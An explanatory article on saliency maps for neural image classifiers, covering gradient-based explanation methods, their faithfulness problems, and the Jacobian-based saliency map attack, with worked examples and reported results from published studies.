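# Saliency methods for locating the input features that matter to image classifiers, in explanation and attack

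## Image classifiers, class scores and what a saliency map shows

A saliency map is an array that gives each pixel or region of one image a score for its influence on the output of an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes such as "husky" or "stop sign". Software usually displays the map as a heatmap over the picture. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute their output through layers of simple arithmetic with millions of learned numbers. Nobody can read the reason for a decision directly from those numbers, and a saliency map is an attempt to show that reason on the picture.

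Developers and researchers use the scores to explain a classifier's decision. If the map for "husky" highlights the snow and not the dog, something is wrong with the classifier or the map. Attackers, and researchers who study attacks, use the scores to choose which pixels to change to cause a wrong decision.

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used saliency maps to visualize what a network had learned, ranking an image's pixels by their influence on a class score. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) extended these maps into the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which repeatedly changes the pixels that do most to move the classifier toward a chosen wrong class.

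### From pixels to class scores

The input to a classifier is an array of numbers. In a grayscale image, each pixel has one number for its brightness, usually from 0 to 1. The network that Papernot and colleagues attacked classifies 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, so its input is 784 numbers. A color image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue.

A convolutional network, the standard design for many years, processes this array with small learned detectors. Each detector slides across the image, and at every position it multiplies the values in a small window by its weights and adds up the products. In the most common version, it then replaces a negative total with zero. The grid of responses from one detector is called a feature map. *Network In Network* (Lin, Chen and Yan, 2013) writes the response at one position as max(w·x, 0), where x is the patch of input centered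 there and w holds the detector's weights.

The digit network has 20 detectors of 5 × 5 pixels in its first convolutional layer and 50 in its second. The second-layer detectors slide over the first layer's feature maps, so each response depends on a larger area of the image. In a deep network, one cell of the last feature maps can depend on a large part of the image. These maps are therefore coarse, and a saliency map built from them scores regions, while one built on the input scores single pixels.

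The network still has to turn its grids into one number per class, the class score (or logit). Older designs did this with fully connected layers, in which every unit draws on every cell of every feature map. Lin and colleagues objected that such layers "act as a black box" between the features and the classes. They used global average pooling instead, which reduces each feature map to its average. The last layer of their network has one feature map per class, so each map's average is the score for its class. This version had an error of 10.41% on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, compared with 10.88% for the better of two fully connected versions.

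The accuracy gain is modest. It is more useful for saliency that an average over positions can be separated into each position's contribution. Class activation mapping (CAM), a weighted sum of the last feature maps, depends on this property.

Class scores can be any size, positive or negative. A last step, softmax, turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

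P(c) = exp(S(c)) / [sum of exp(S(k)) over all classes k]

The class with the highest score also gets the highest probability, and the classifier outputs that class.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes the vision transformer, which divides an image into square patches instead of sliding detectors across it. An image of height H and width W contains N = HW/P² patches of side P, so a 512 × 512 pixel image has 1,024 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. A learned linear map converts each patch into a vector, and the network adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position. Self-attention layers then let each patch's vector draw on every other patch, however far apart they are, whereas each layer of a convolutional network combines only neighboring positions.

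In this kind of transformer, an extra vector, the class token, passes through the layers alongside the patches, and the final classification layer takes only the class token as input. The class score is therefore not an average over positions, so it is harder to split by position than a score computed from pooled feature maps.

### A classifier with four pixels

A very small classifier has most of these parts and is easy to work through by hand. Its image has four pixels with brightness x = (1, 0.45, 0, 0.7). Two detectors each process one pixel at a time. The first detector's response, A1 = min(2x, 1), rises with brightness until it levels off at 1 at half brightness. The second's response, A2 = max(0, 2x − 1), stays at 0 up to half brightness, then rises.

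| Pixel | Brightness x | A1 = min(2x, 1) | A2 = max(0, 2x − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Sum | | 2.9 | 1.4 |

There are two classes, s and t. The score of s is the sum of 2·A1 − A2 over the four pixels, which is 2 × 2.9 − 1.4 = 4.4. The score of t is the sum of 2·A2, which is 2.8. The classifier therefore outputs s. (This example uses sums instead of averages. Averaging would divide both scores by four without changing their order.) The second detector lowers the score of s and raises the score of t. A very bright pixel therefore has opposing effects on the score of s, because it activates the first detector fully but also activates the second.

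Softmax gives s a probability of 0.83 and t a probability of 0.17. If the score of t fell from 2.8 to 1.8 while the score of s stayed at 4.4, the probability of s would rise to 0.93, although the evidence for s had not changed. Simonyan and colleagues generated artificial images that maximize a class's score rather than its probability, because a search can raise the probability just by lowering the scores of other classes. The images were less clear when they maximized the probability.

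### Gradients and the Jacobian

The gradient of a class score is a list of rates, one for each pixel. Each rate is how fast the score changes as that pixel changes slightly and all the others stay fixed. If a pixel's rate is 3, brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03; if the rate is −3, it lowers the score by about 0.03. Computing the gradient takes little computation beyond what training already uses for backpropagation, which works backward through the layers to find how each weight affects the error. Starting from a class score and continuing back to the pixels, the same procedure gives that score's gradient in a single pass.

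The rates hold only near the given image. Papernot and colleagues show this with a toy network that has two inputs and one output. They trained it to compute the logical AND, so that the output should be close to 1 only when both inputs round to 1. With inputs (1, 0.37) the output was 0.11, and with inputs (1, 0.43) it was 0.95. Between those points the output rises at an average rate of about 14 per unit of input, which cannot continue for long because the output always stays between 0 and 1. Where either input is close to 0, the rate is also close to 0, so someone looking at the gradient there could not tell that the output rises steeply farther along.

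The Jacobian is the table of gradients for all classes, with one entry for each pair of pixel and class. It has 7,840 entries for the digit network, which has 784 pixels and ten classes, and eight for the four-pixel classifier. An explanation of why a classifier favors s can start from the gradient of s alone, but someone who wants to turn an s into a t has to know how each pixel affects both scores, since a pixel that raises t may raise s even more. Papernot and colleagues call the table the "forward derivative" because they compute it from the input layer toward the output.

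### Adversarial examples and how to count changes

The AND network also gives a small example of the kind of error an attacker wants. An input of 0.43 rounds to 0, so the right answer for (1, 0.43) is 0, but the output of 0.95 rounds to 1. For pictures, an adversarial example is an input altered so that a classifier gets it wrong while people still recognize the original content. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that a "hardly perceptible perturbation" could make a network misclassify an image. The same perturbation could also fool a second network trained on different pictures, so the weakness was not specific to one training run. The US standards institute NIST (2025) lists among the well-known cases stop signs that classifiers mistook for speed limit signs.

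An attack is targeted if the attacker picks the wrong class in advance, as JSMA requires, and untargeted if any wrong class will do. It is a white-box attack if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, though in practice the knowledge needed can be slightly less. Papernot and colleagues need the network's architecture and learned weights, but not its training images. Computing gradients requires this access whether the aim is to explain a decision or to change it, and both uses start with the same calculation on the same weights.

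The size of an attacker's change to an image depends on how it is measured. The L0 distance is the number of pixels or input values that differ between two images, regardless of how much each one differs. In the small example, changing pixel 3 from 0 to 1 gives an L0 distance of 1. Changing all four pixels by 0.01 gives an L0 distance of 4, though no one would notice the change. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, so it is larger for the first alteration (1) than for the second (0.01).

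For color images, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count a pixel once toward the L0 distance if any of its three color values differs. Some other attacks are measured by counting each value separately, so figures from the two conventions are not comparable. Carlini and Wagner also warn that no distance metric perfectly measures how similar two images look to people. An altered image with a low L0 distance from the original can still have plainly visible specks. L0 is still the natural measure for an attack that starts from a saliency map, because an attacker who may change only a few pixels needs a ranking of pixels.

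### Predicting where people look

"Saliency map" also has an older meaning, which is still an active research topic. *A model of saliency-based visual attention for rapid scene analysis* (Itti, Koch and Niebur, 1998) describes a model, based on the early visual system of primates, that combines image features at several scales into one map and attends to locations in order of decreasing saliency. Later models in this line predict where people look. The two fields are easier to confuse because they share some methods. DeepGaze IIE, which *Semantic Saliency from Multi-Modal Large Language Model Scene Understanding Maps* (2026) uses as an upper reference point, passes an image through networks pretrained for classification, but its developers trained the final stage on recordings of human eye movements, so it predicts gaze.

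Researchers can test a model's predictions of where people look against evidence from outside the model. They can track the eyes of about fifteen people per picture and check how much probability the model gave to the places where those people looked. The highest score a model could reach is less certain. The usual estimate of this ceiling is how well other people's fixations predict those of one person, but Agrawal, Hollmann and Kümmerer (2026) point out in *Raising the Ceiling* that the best models now match or exceed it on several benchmarks. They take this as a sign that the ceiling was too low, and their own way of estimating it gives higher values.

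No comparable recording exists for a map of a classifier's decision. Human gaze is not evidence of what influenced the decision, because that depends on the network. If a classifier recognizes boats by the water around them, a good map shows bright water and a dim boat, regardless of where people look.

### Five meanings of influence

Researchers do not agree on what these maps are for, as Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, complain. "Why husky?" and "Why husky and not Shih-tzu?" are different questions about the same picture. A map that highlights the texture of the fur might help to separate two breeds and be irrelevant to why the classifier chose a dog over a cat. They define faithfulness as the degree to which an explanation reflects the model's actual decision process, which a map can lack however plausible it looks. But nobody can check a map for faithfulness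 without first settling which kind of influence its scores stand for. The main methods measure five:

- Sensitivity is the rate at which a class score changes when a pixel changes slightly.
- Usefulness to an attacker is how much a change to a pixel helps to raise the score of a chosen wrong class relative to the others.
- Class evidence in internal features is how strongly the network's detectors respond at a region, with each detector weighted by how much it counts for or against the class.
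- Contribution against a baseline is a pixel's share of the difference between the score of the image and the score of a reference image that stands for the absence of information, such as a black one.
- The effect of removal is how far the score moves when someone blanks out a pixel or region and runs the classifier again.

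## The gradient of the class score as a measure of sensitivity

Of the five kinds of influence, sensitivity is the cheapest to measure, because the gradient of a class score already contains it. To justify reading the gradient as a saliency map, Simonyan and colleagues started from a classifier so simple that nobody would need a map for it. Its class score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant:

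S(x) = w·x + b

Here the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters to the class. A deep network's score is not a weighted sum of pixels, but close to a given image x₀ a weighted sum approximates it:

S(x) ≈ S(x₀) + w·(x − x₀), where w is the gradient of S at x₀

This is the first-order Taylor expansion of the score.

In the saliency map of a grayscale image, each pixel's value is the absolute value of the derivative of the class score with respect to that pixel. A color pixel has three derivatives, one per channel, and its saliency is the largest of their absolute values. One backward pass through the network gives the whole map. Pixels with high saliency are those that "need to be changed the least to affect the class score the most". Simonyan and colleagues expected these pixels to lie on the object, although the derivation doesn't guarantee it.

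They tested this expectation in the 2013 ImageNet challenge (ILSVRC-2013), a contest on photographs in 1,000 classes that included the task of drawing a box around the object. Since a map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, they used it as a starting point for GraphCut, a method that separates foreground from background by color. They estimated the object's colors from the 5% of pixels with the highest saliency and the background's colors from the 30% with the lowest. They then drew the box around the largest connected piece of foreground. With five guesses allowed per image, the method failed on 46.4% of the test images. The winner, which did not rely on class labels alone, failed on 29.9%. The group's own entry from the year before, which had been trained on object positions, failed on 50.0%.

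So a network trained only on class labels had learned something about where objects are, and its gradient contained some of that information. However, the 46.4% result depended on both the map and the color matching. Class activation mapping later located objects more accurately.

### A blank pixel in first place

In the four-pixel classifier, each pixel adds 2·A1 − A2 to the score of s. As the pixel brightens, that amount rises at a rate of 4 until half brightness, then falls at a rate of 2.

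| Pixel | Brightness | Amount it adds to the score of s | Gradient of s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 1.8 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 1.6 | −2 |

The gradient is (−2, 4, 4, −2), so the saliency map is (2, 4, 4, 2). Pixel 3 ties with pixel 2 for the highest saliency, although it is black and adds nothing to the score of 4.4. The gradient is correct, because brightening pixel 3 slightly would raise the score as fast as brightening pixel 2. But the map will mislead a reader who wants to know which pixels produced the score.

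The opposite mistake is also possible. Without the second detector, pixels 1 and 4 would each add 2 to the score, the most any pixel can, and the gradient would be (0, 4, 4, 0). The two pixels that contribute most would have no saliency, because the detector's output has leveled off for them. This is called saturation, and it can happen wherever more evidence from some part of the image would no longer raise the score.

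Multiplying each rate by the pixel's brightness would remove the blank pixel from the map, but it would also remove every black object, as Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad*. They also discuss whether to drop the signs of the rates. For handwritten digits, which are always white, a positive rate is evidence for the class, so the sign is worth keeping. In photographs, a ball has negative rates if it is darker than its background and positive rates if it is lighter, and they found the absolute values clearer.

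### Why real gradient maps look noisy

The gradient map of a photograph usually looks like scattered bright dots, with the object only roughly visible among them. A few pixels have such high values that the rest of the map can look almost black unless the top 1% of values are capped.

Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the rates themselves change sharply with small changes to the image. The usual max(x, 0) step after each detector is called a ReLU (rectified linear unit). A network built from ReLUs is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the borders. The four-pixel classifier has one such border per pixel, at half brightness. Pixel 2 is just below its border, and brightening it by 0.06, a barely noticeable change, would turn its rate from 4 to −2. A deep network has vastly more borders. Smilkov and colleagues tracked the three rates of one pixel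 in a photograph while adding noise too faint to see. The rates changed a great deal, even though the network classified every image along the way correctly.

Their remedy, SmoothGrad, is to average the maps of many noisy copies of the image:

M̂(x) = (1/n) · [sum of M(x + noise) over n noisy copies]

M is the gradient, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. They recommend a σ of 10–20% of the range of pixel values and saw little improvement beyond 50 noisy copies. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still uses about 50 copies, with noise of 5–20%.

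With σ = 0.1 (and formulas that continue slightly below zero brightness), SmoothGrad turns the example's gradient into about (−2, 2.1, 4, −1.9). Pixel 2 is above half brightness in 31% of the copies, so its average is 0.69 × 4 − 0.31 × 2 ≈ 2.1, which no longer depends on which side of that border the pixel is on. But the blank pixel now has the largest value, with no other pixel tied with it. Averaging over nearby images makes the gradient a more stable measure of sensitivity, but it still doesn't measure how much each pixel contributes to the score.

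Averaging also changes which classifier the map describes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the signed average is the exact gradient of a smoothed classifier, whose score is the original score averaged over noisy copies of the image. Taking absolute values before averaging produces a map that is not the gradient of any smoothed classifier. In the example, it would give pixel 2 a value of 3.4 instead of 2.1.

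The choice of σ partly determines the size of the patterns in the map. Taking a gradient amplifies fine detail and averaging over noise suppresses it, so together they act as a band-pass filter, as *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) describes. Smilkov and colleagues chose their range of σ by eye because they had no quantitative test. Looking through 200 images, they found SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than plain gradients, especially for objects on a uniform background. This comparison was also visual, and a map can look good just because it resembles the object.

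Some of the noise comes from the network's design. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) shows this with a 16 × 16 image and a 2 × 2 detector that moves two pixels at a time, so each pixel is multiplied by only one of the detector's four weights. If the weights are 1, 1, 1 and −1, the gradient of the summed responses is a regular grid of 1s and −1s, even though the image is uniform. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block of a feature map, has a similar effect because backpropagation passes the whole gradient to that value and none to its neighbors.

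Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured how much fine detail the gradient contains at each layer of ResNet-50, a common 50-layer convolutional network. The amount of detail jumped at every max-pooling step. An untrained copy of the network showed much the same jumps, so training had not caused them, and a version with average pooling differed clearly from both. When they filtered out the fine detail, the gradient still predicted the effect of small changes to the image almost as well as before.

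Others attribute the noise to what the network has learned. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, propose that it arises when irrelevant features pass through the ReLUs, and they remove it by cutting off weak signals at each layer during backpropagation. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) argues that a noisy gradient reflects a network's real reliance on fine detail. If that is right, smoothing makes a map look cleaner but less faithful to the network. The untrained network is good evidence that part of the noise is an artifact of pooling, but it doesn't show how much of the rest the classifier uses.

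### Three rules for going back through a ReLU

Two older methods produce cleaner maps by altering the backward pass. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, introduced DeconvNet to show which pattern in an image had activated a given detector. It starts from one response, sets all others in that layer to zero, and works back to the pixels. At each layer it puts values back where max-pooling found the maxima, replaces negative values with zero, and applies the layer's detectors in reverse. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this procedure matches a gradient computation except in how it treats ReLUs.

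A ReLU passes its input forward if the input is positive. In the backward pass, the plain gradient passes through the ReLU if that input was positive. DeconvNet ignores the input and lets the backward signal through if the signal itself is positive. Guided backpropagation, introduced in *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014), lets the signal through only if both it and the input are positive.

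| Input to the ReLU | Backward signal | Plain gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Springenberg and colleagues needed a new rule, guided backpropagation, because their network had no max-pooling and therefore no recorded positions of maxima for DeconvNet to use. For higher layers, DeconvNet failed to produce recognizable structure, while guided backpropagation produced sharp images with or without those positions.

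Neither method computes a true gradient, as the papers that introduced them acknowledge, and the four-pixel classifier shows what can go wrong. Its first detector, min(2x, 1), can be built from ReLUs as 1 − max(0, 1 − 2x) or as max(0, 2x + 1) − 1 − max(0, 2x − 1). Both give the same response at every brightness from 0 to 1, so the choice changes neither the classifier's scores nor the gradient, (−2, 4, 4, −2). But guided backpropagation gives (0, 0, 0, 0) for the first construction, where it blocks every signal, and (4, 4, 4, 4) for the second. Its output therefore depends on how the network is built as well as on what the network computes, which makes it hard to say which kind of influence the sharp pictures measure. Guided backpropagation also does poorly in tests that randomize a network's weights.

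### Do gradients highlight what matters to the decision?

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) argue in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that even a noise-free gradient may reveal little about the decision. Softmax probabilities stay the same when the same amount is added to every class score, even if that amount differs from image to image. Adding an arbitrary function of the image to all the scores can therefore change every score's gradient without changing any prediction.

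In the example, suppose we add 10 times the brightness of pixel 1 to both scores. They become 14.4 and 12.8, and the probability of s is still 0.83. But the gradient of s is now (8, 4, 4, −2), so pixel 1 ranks first instead of joint last. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, made the same kind of change to VGG19, a well-known image classifier. They added ten times the summed responses in the top left corner of the last pooling layer to every class score. Grad-CAM, which weights feature maps by averaged gradients, then highlighted the top left corner whether it was used to locate a soccer ball, a maze or a dog.

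With the gradient of the probability instead, the heatmaps of Lerma and Lucas did not change. But this gradient also depends on how the pixels affect the other classes. In the example, the gradient of the probability of s is about (−0.84, 0.56, 0.56, −0.84), which ranks pixels 1 and 4 first because brightening them both lowers s and raises t. Simonyan and colleagues had used scores to keep out the influence of other classes. Srinivas and Fleuret also distrust gradients of the loss, the measure of error that training minimizes and that depends only on the probabilities. When a classifier is very confident, these gradients are close to zero and small disturbances can outweigh them.

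Classifiers in ordinary use don't have arbitrary functions added to them, and their gradient maps do tend to highlight the area around the object. Srinivas and Fleuret asked why, since training on labels does not require this. They hypothesized that a class score is also a rough estimate of how typical an image is of its class. The gradient of the dog score would then point toward more typical images of dogs, and so would have the shape of a dog.

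To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One version had an extra training term (score matching) that improves the hidden estimate, and another had a term that worsens it. They then generated images by following each network's gradients and measured how often an independent classifier recognized them. The classifier was right for 59% of the images from the ordinary network, 73% with the improved estimate and 16% with the worsened one. It was right for 80% of the images from a network trained instead to keep its gradients small.

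The improved networks' gradients were also better for finding pixels that could be replaced without loss of accuracy. This was true even when the ordinary network classified the altered images, so another network's gradients explained the ordinary network better than its own did. This fits the idea that a good-looking gradient map contains more information about what dogs look like than about how a particular classifier recognizes them. Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid gradients of class scores for explanation, or at least to use them only on networks trained in one of the two ways that improved them. Training for small gradients lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, and score matching lowered it by 5.8.

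Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, question the practice in a different way. Without changing the classifier, they test whether pixels with larger gradients matter more to its predictions than pixels with smaller ones. They rank each image's pixels by gradient and make two new datasets, one with only the top-ranked pixels and the other with only the same number of bottom-ranked pixels. They then train a fresh network on each and compare accuracies. If the assumption holds, the network trained on the top-ranked pixels should be more accurate.

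For a small fully connected network on photographs of house numbers, the top-ranked pixels did better than the bottom-ranked ones. On pictures of clothing, the ranking was mostly no better than a random one. For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the bottom-ranked pixels did better whenever the datasets kept less than 40% of the pixels. The results were similar for gradients of the loss, so switching from scores to probabilities does not remove the problem.

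A retrained network may use different pixels from the original, which limits what retraining can show about the original. Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which the informative part of each image is known. Each image has two blocks, stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other a fixed pattern of lines that carries no information. The trained networks were 99.99% accurate and almost never changed their answer when the uninformative block was blacked out, yet their gradients highlighted both blocks. When the digit was always in the top block, the gradients highlighted only that block.

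Shah and colleagues use the term feature leakage for this effect, in which the gradient for one image also marks places where the digit appears in other images. For a simplified version of the dataset, they prove that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer can separate the classes as well as possible while its gradients are equally large in every block where the signal can appear and zero in blocks where it never does.

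As with the blank pixel, the gradient correctly measures sensitivity, but it is a mistake to read it as a list of what the network used. The network has to respond to a digit in either position, so its score is sensitive in both. Sensitivity and use coincide when the digit stays in one place, but the position of objects in photographs varies.

### Why adversarial training cleans up the maps

Shah and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks met the assumption well. These networks are trained on adversarial examples so that small changes fool them less. Their gradients highlighted the digit and suppressed the other block. The pixels ranked highest by these gradients also performed best in the retraining test on all four real datasets, and the margin grew with the size of the changes used in training.

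Earlier work had noticed the improvement by eye. *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (Mangla, Singh and Balasubramanian, 2020) reviews experiments in which adversarially trained networks relied more on shape and less on texture, and had saliency maps that people found easier to interpret. Etmann and colleagues, whom the paper cites, measured how well the map aligns with the image. They found that alignment always increases with robustness in a linear classifier, but that the two are only weakly related in neural networks.

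Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, explain why the maps become sparse, with most values near zero. The usual form of adversarial training lets an attacker change every pixel by up to a small budget ε, which is a limit on the L∞ distance. The attacker's best move is to shift each pixel by the full ε in the harmful direction. To first order, the damage to the score is

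ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … )

which is ε times the L1 norm of the gradient, the sum of its absolute values. For the four-pixel image and ε = 0.01, the score of s can fall by 0.01 × 12 = 0.12. A network that learns to withstand such attacks is in effect paying a penalty on this sum. Penalties of this type are known to produce zeros. Cutting a rate from 0.1 to 0 saves as much as cutting one from 4 to 3.9, whereas a penalty on squares would save almost nothing on the small rate and leave it in place.

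Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer and two classes. As the data and the network grow and the budget shrinks at a suitable rate, training converges to a classifier that, among the most accurate ones, has the smallest combination of average L1 gradient norm and complexity. The proof covers a close variant of adversarial training and does not extend to deep networks, where the evidence is experimental. In ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, larger budgets gave sparser gradients, and even a small budget that hardly affected accuracy lowered the L1 norm significantly. Their most informative check was to train against attacks limited in L2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance between images. Sparsity did not increase in that case, where the matching penalty does not favor gradients with many zeros.

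Sparsity does not explain why the surviving pixels lie on the object. The networks with clean maps in the two-block experiment were trained against L2 attacks, so clean maps do not seem to need an L1 penalty. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation that covers this case. They divide an image into signal, which carries information about the class, and distractor, which does not. An ideal classifier ignores changes to the distractor, so its gradient lies entirely on the signal. Robust training discourages sensitivity in every direction, but the network still has to classify its training images, so it keeps the sensitivity it needs for that and loses most of the rest.

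They prove the result for the ideal classifier, and their experiments with several kinds of robust training support extending it to real robust networks. Too much robustness spoils the effect, and an image can't always be divided into signal and distractor, because with many varied classes the background is often informative too. Robust training also produces a different classifier, usually one that is less accurate on ordinary images, and its clean maps don't reliably show what a conventionally trained network does with the same picture.

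## Jacobian-based saliency for choosing which pixels to attack

To choose which pixels to change, JSMA takes two rates for each pixel from the Jacobian:

a = the rate at which the score of the target class changes as the pixel brightens

b = the sum of the same rates for all the other classes

Papernot and colleagues define the pixel's adversarial saliency as

0 if a < 0 or b > 0, and a · |b| otherwise

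A pixel counts only if brightening it raises the target class and lowers the others taken together. Darkening a pixel reverses both effects, so the map for darkening has the conditions the other way round:

0 if a > 0 or b < 0, and |a| · b otherwise

Simonyan's map drops the signs of the rates. An attacker needs them, because they show which way to change a pixel.

In the example, only the second detector affects t, so the gradient of t is (4, 0, 0, 4). The gradient of s is (−2, 4, 4, −2), as before.

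| Pixel | Brightness | Effect on t (a) | Effect on s (b) | Saliency for raising | Saliency for lowering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | −2 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 4 | −2 | 8 | 0 |

Pixels 1 and 4 tie with a saliency of 8, but pixel 1 is already at full brightness. Raising pixel 4 alone from 0.7 to 1 takes t from 2.8 to 4.0 and s from 4.4 to 3.8, so the classifier now predicts t.

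The attack succeeds, but pixel 2 would have been a better choice than pixel 4. Raising pixel 2 to full brightness would give t = 4.8 and s = 3.6, a lead of 1.2 instead of 0.2. Pixel 2 has a saliency of 0 because the rates describe only small changes, and it starts to favor t only past half brightness.

The map for lowering also misses an attack, for a different reason. Turning pixel 2 black would cut s to 2.6 and leave t at 2.8, which is enough to change the answer. But the map multiplies a pixel's effect on t by its effect on s, and lowering pixel 2 has no effect on t, so its score is zero however much it lowers s.

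### The greedy loop and the search over pairs

An attack usually has to change many pixels. JSMA computes the Jacobian at the current image, builds the saliency map, changes the pixels with the highest saliency by a fixed step θ, and runs the classifier again. It repeats this until the classifier outputs the target class, the number of changed pixels reaches a limit, or no usable pixels are left. Papernot and colleagues set θ to +1, which turns any pixel fully white, and then removed that pixel from the search. Smaller steps required changing more pixels. The search never undoes a change that turns out to be unhelpful.

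In practice, few single pixels meet both conditions, so JSMA scores pairs. It sums a over the two pixels, does the same for b, and then applies the conditions to the sums. Papernot and colleagues give the example of one pixel with a = 5 and b = 0.1 and another with a = −0.5 and b = −6. The first fails because it slightly raises the other classes' outputs, and the second because it slightly lowers the target's output. Together they have a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, so the pair passes with a saliency of about 26.6.

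Pairing can also rule out a good pixel. If the search in the four-pixel example leaves out pixel 1 because it cannot get brighter, pixel 4 has to pair with pixel 2 or pixel 3. Either partner brings b to +2, so no pair qualifies and the attack stops, although changing pixel 4 alone would have succeeded. The original algorithm happens to avoid this because it starts with all pixels in the search. It picks pixels 1 and 4, with a saliency of 8 × 4 = 32, and raising them leaves pixel 1 at the value it already has.

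The drawback of using pairs is that there are so many. A 28 × 28 image has 306,936 pixel pairs. A color image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, which form about 11 billion pairs, and storing one four-byte number for each pair would take 45 gigabytes.

### Class scores or probabilities

Papernot and colleagues first write the map in terms of probabilities, but their implementation computes the derivatives at the layer before softmax because they found that softmax produces extreme derivatives, which made the maps less accurate. For example, with a loss based on the target's probability, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about one millionth near the original image and about one half at the closest adversarial example.

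Using probabilities also makes the second condition redundant. Probabilities always add up to 1, so whatever the target class gains, the other classes lose. This means b is always −a, and the saliency is a². With class scores, the two rates are independent, so both conditions are needed.

The attack can change fewer pixels when it uses probabilities instead of class scores. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, tested both versions on small convolutional networks, taking the easiest target class for each image. Both versions succeeded on every image. On handwritten digits, the version with probabilities changed 17.9 pixels on average and the version with class scores changed 52.0. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 15.5 and 42.2.

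The order reversed on networks with defensive distillation, a defense that JSMA's developers had proposed. The defender trains a network with its class scores divided by a constant T before softmax, then trains a second network the same way, using the first network's probabilities as labels. When the second network is used with T set back to 1, its class scores are so far apart that its probabilities are almost exactly 0 or 1, and the gradients of those probabilities almost vanish. With T = 100, the version with probabilities succeeded on only 0.1% of the digits and 4.5% of the CIFAR-10 images, while the version with class scores still succeeded on all of them.

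Early tests of distillation overstated how secure it made networks. They showed the success rate of attacks falling from 95% to 0.5%, but the defense's developers told Carlini and Wagner that they had switched JSMA to probabilities when testing it on distilled networks. Distillation had removed the signal that this version of the attack follows, but the networks were about as easy to fool as before. Carlini and Wagner's own attacks fooled them every time.

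### The study of handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues tested JSMA on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They took 10,000 images each from the training, validation and test sets and tried to make the classifier label each image as each of the nine other digits, for a total of 270,000 attempts. The attack could change up to 14.5% of the pixels. It succeeded in 97.10% of the attempts, and successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 of 784. Each attempt took less than a second.

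Darkening pixels instead of brightening them succeeded in 64.7% of 9,000 attempts, although the successful attempts changed slightly fewer pixels (3.62%). Papernot and colleagues suggest that darkening pixels removes information the network needs to recognize any digit, including the target.

The results also varied by digit. The easiest digits to change were 1, 7 and 9, and the hardest were 0, 2 and 8. As targets, 0, 8 and 9 were easy, and 1 and 7 were very hard. Much of this is to be expected because the attack can only add white strokes to a black background, so it can build an 8 around a 1 but can't do the reverse. Papernot and colleagues also point to the network's greater confidence in some digits. When they tracked the probabilities during the attacks, the hard cases took more changes to leave the original class, but about as many as usual to reach the target after that.

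The number of nonzero entries in the first saliency map predicted fairly well how hard an image was to turn into the target. Images with fewer nonzero entries were harder to turn.

In another test, the attack started from an entirely black image, once for each target digit. For the targets 0, 2, 3 and 5, the pixels that JSMA turned white formed a clearly recognizable digit. So the map can contain information about the shape of a class, at least when the image contains no other digit. For the other six targets, the network assigned the target class to patterns that did not clearly show the digit.

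To test whether people could still read the altered digits, Papernot and colleagues asked 349 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, whether each picture showed a digit and which one. People named 95.3% of the unaltered digits correctly. For altered digits, they named about 90% correctly when the attack had changed less than 14.29% of the pixels (112 of 784), and 71% above that threshold. JSMA could also change at most 112 pixels in the main experiment, because it changes two at a time and was limited to 14.5% of the pixels, or 113.7.

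Nobody asked the participants whether a picture looked altered, and white specks on a black background are easy to see. They are also easy to detect automatically, because the differences between neighboring pixels were always larger in the attacked images.

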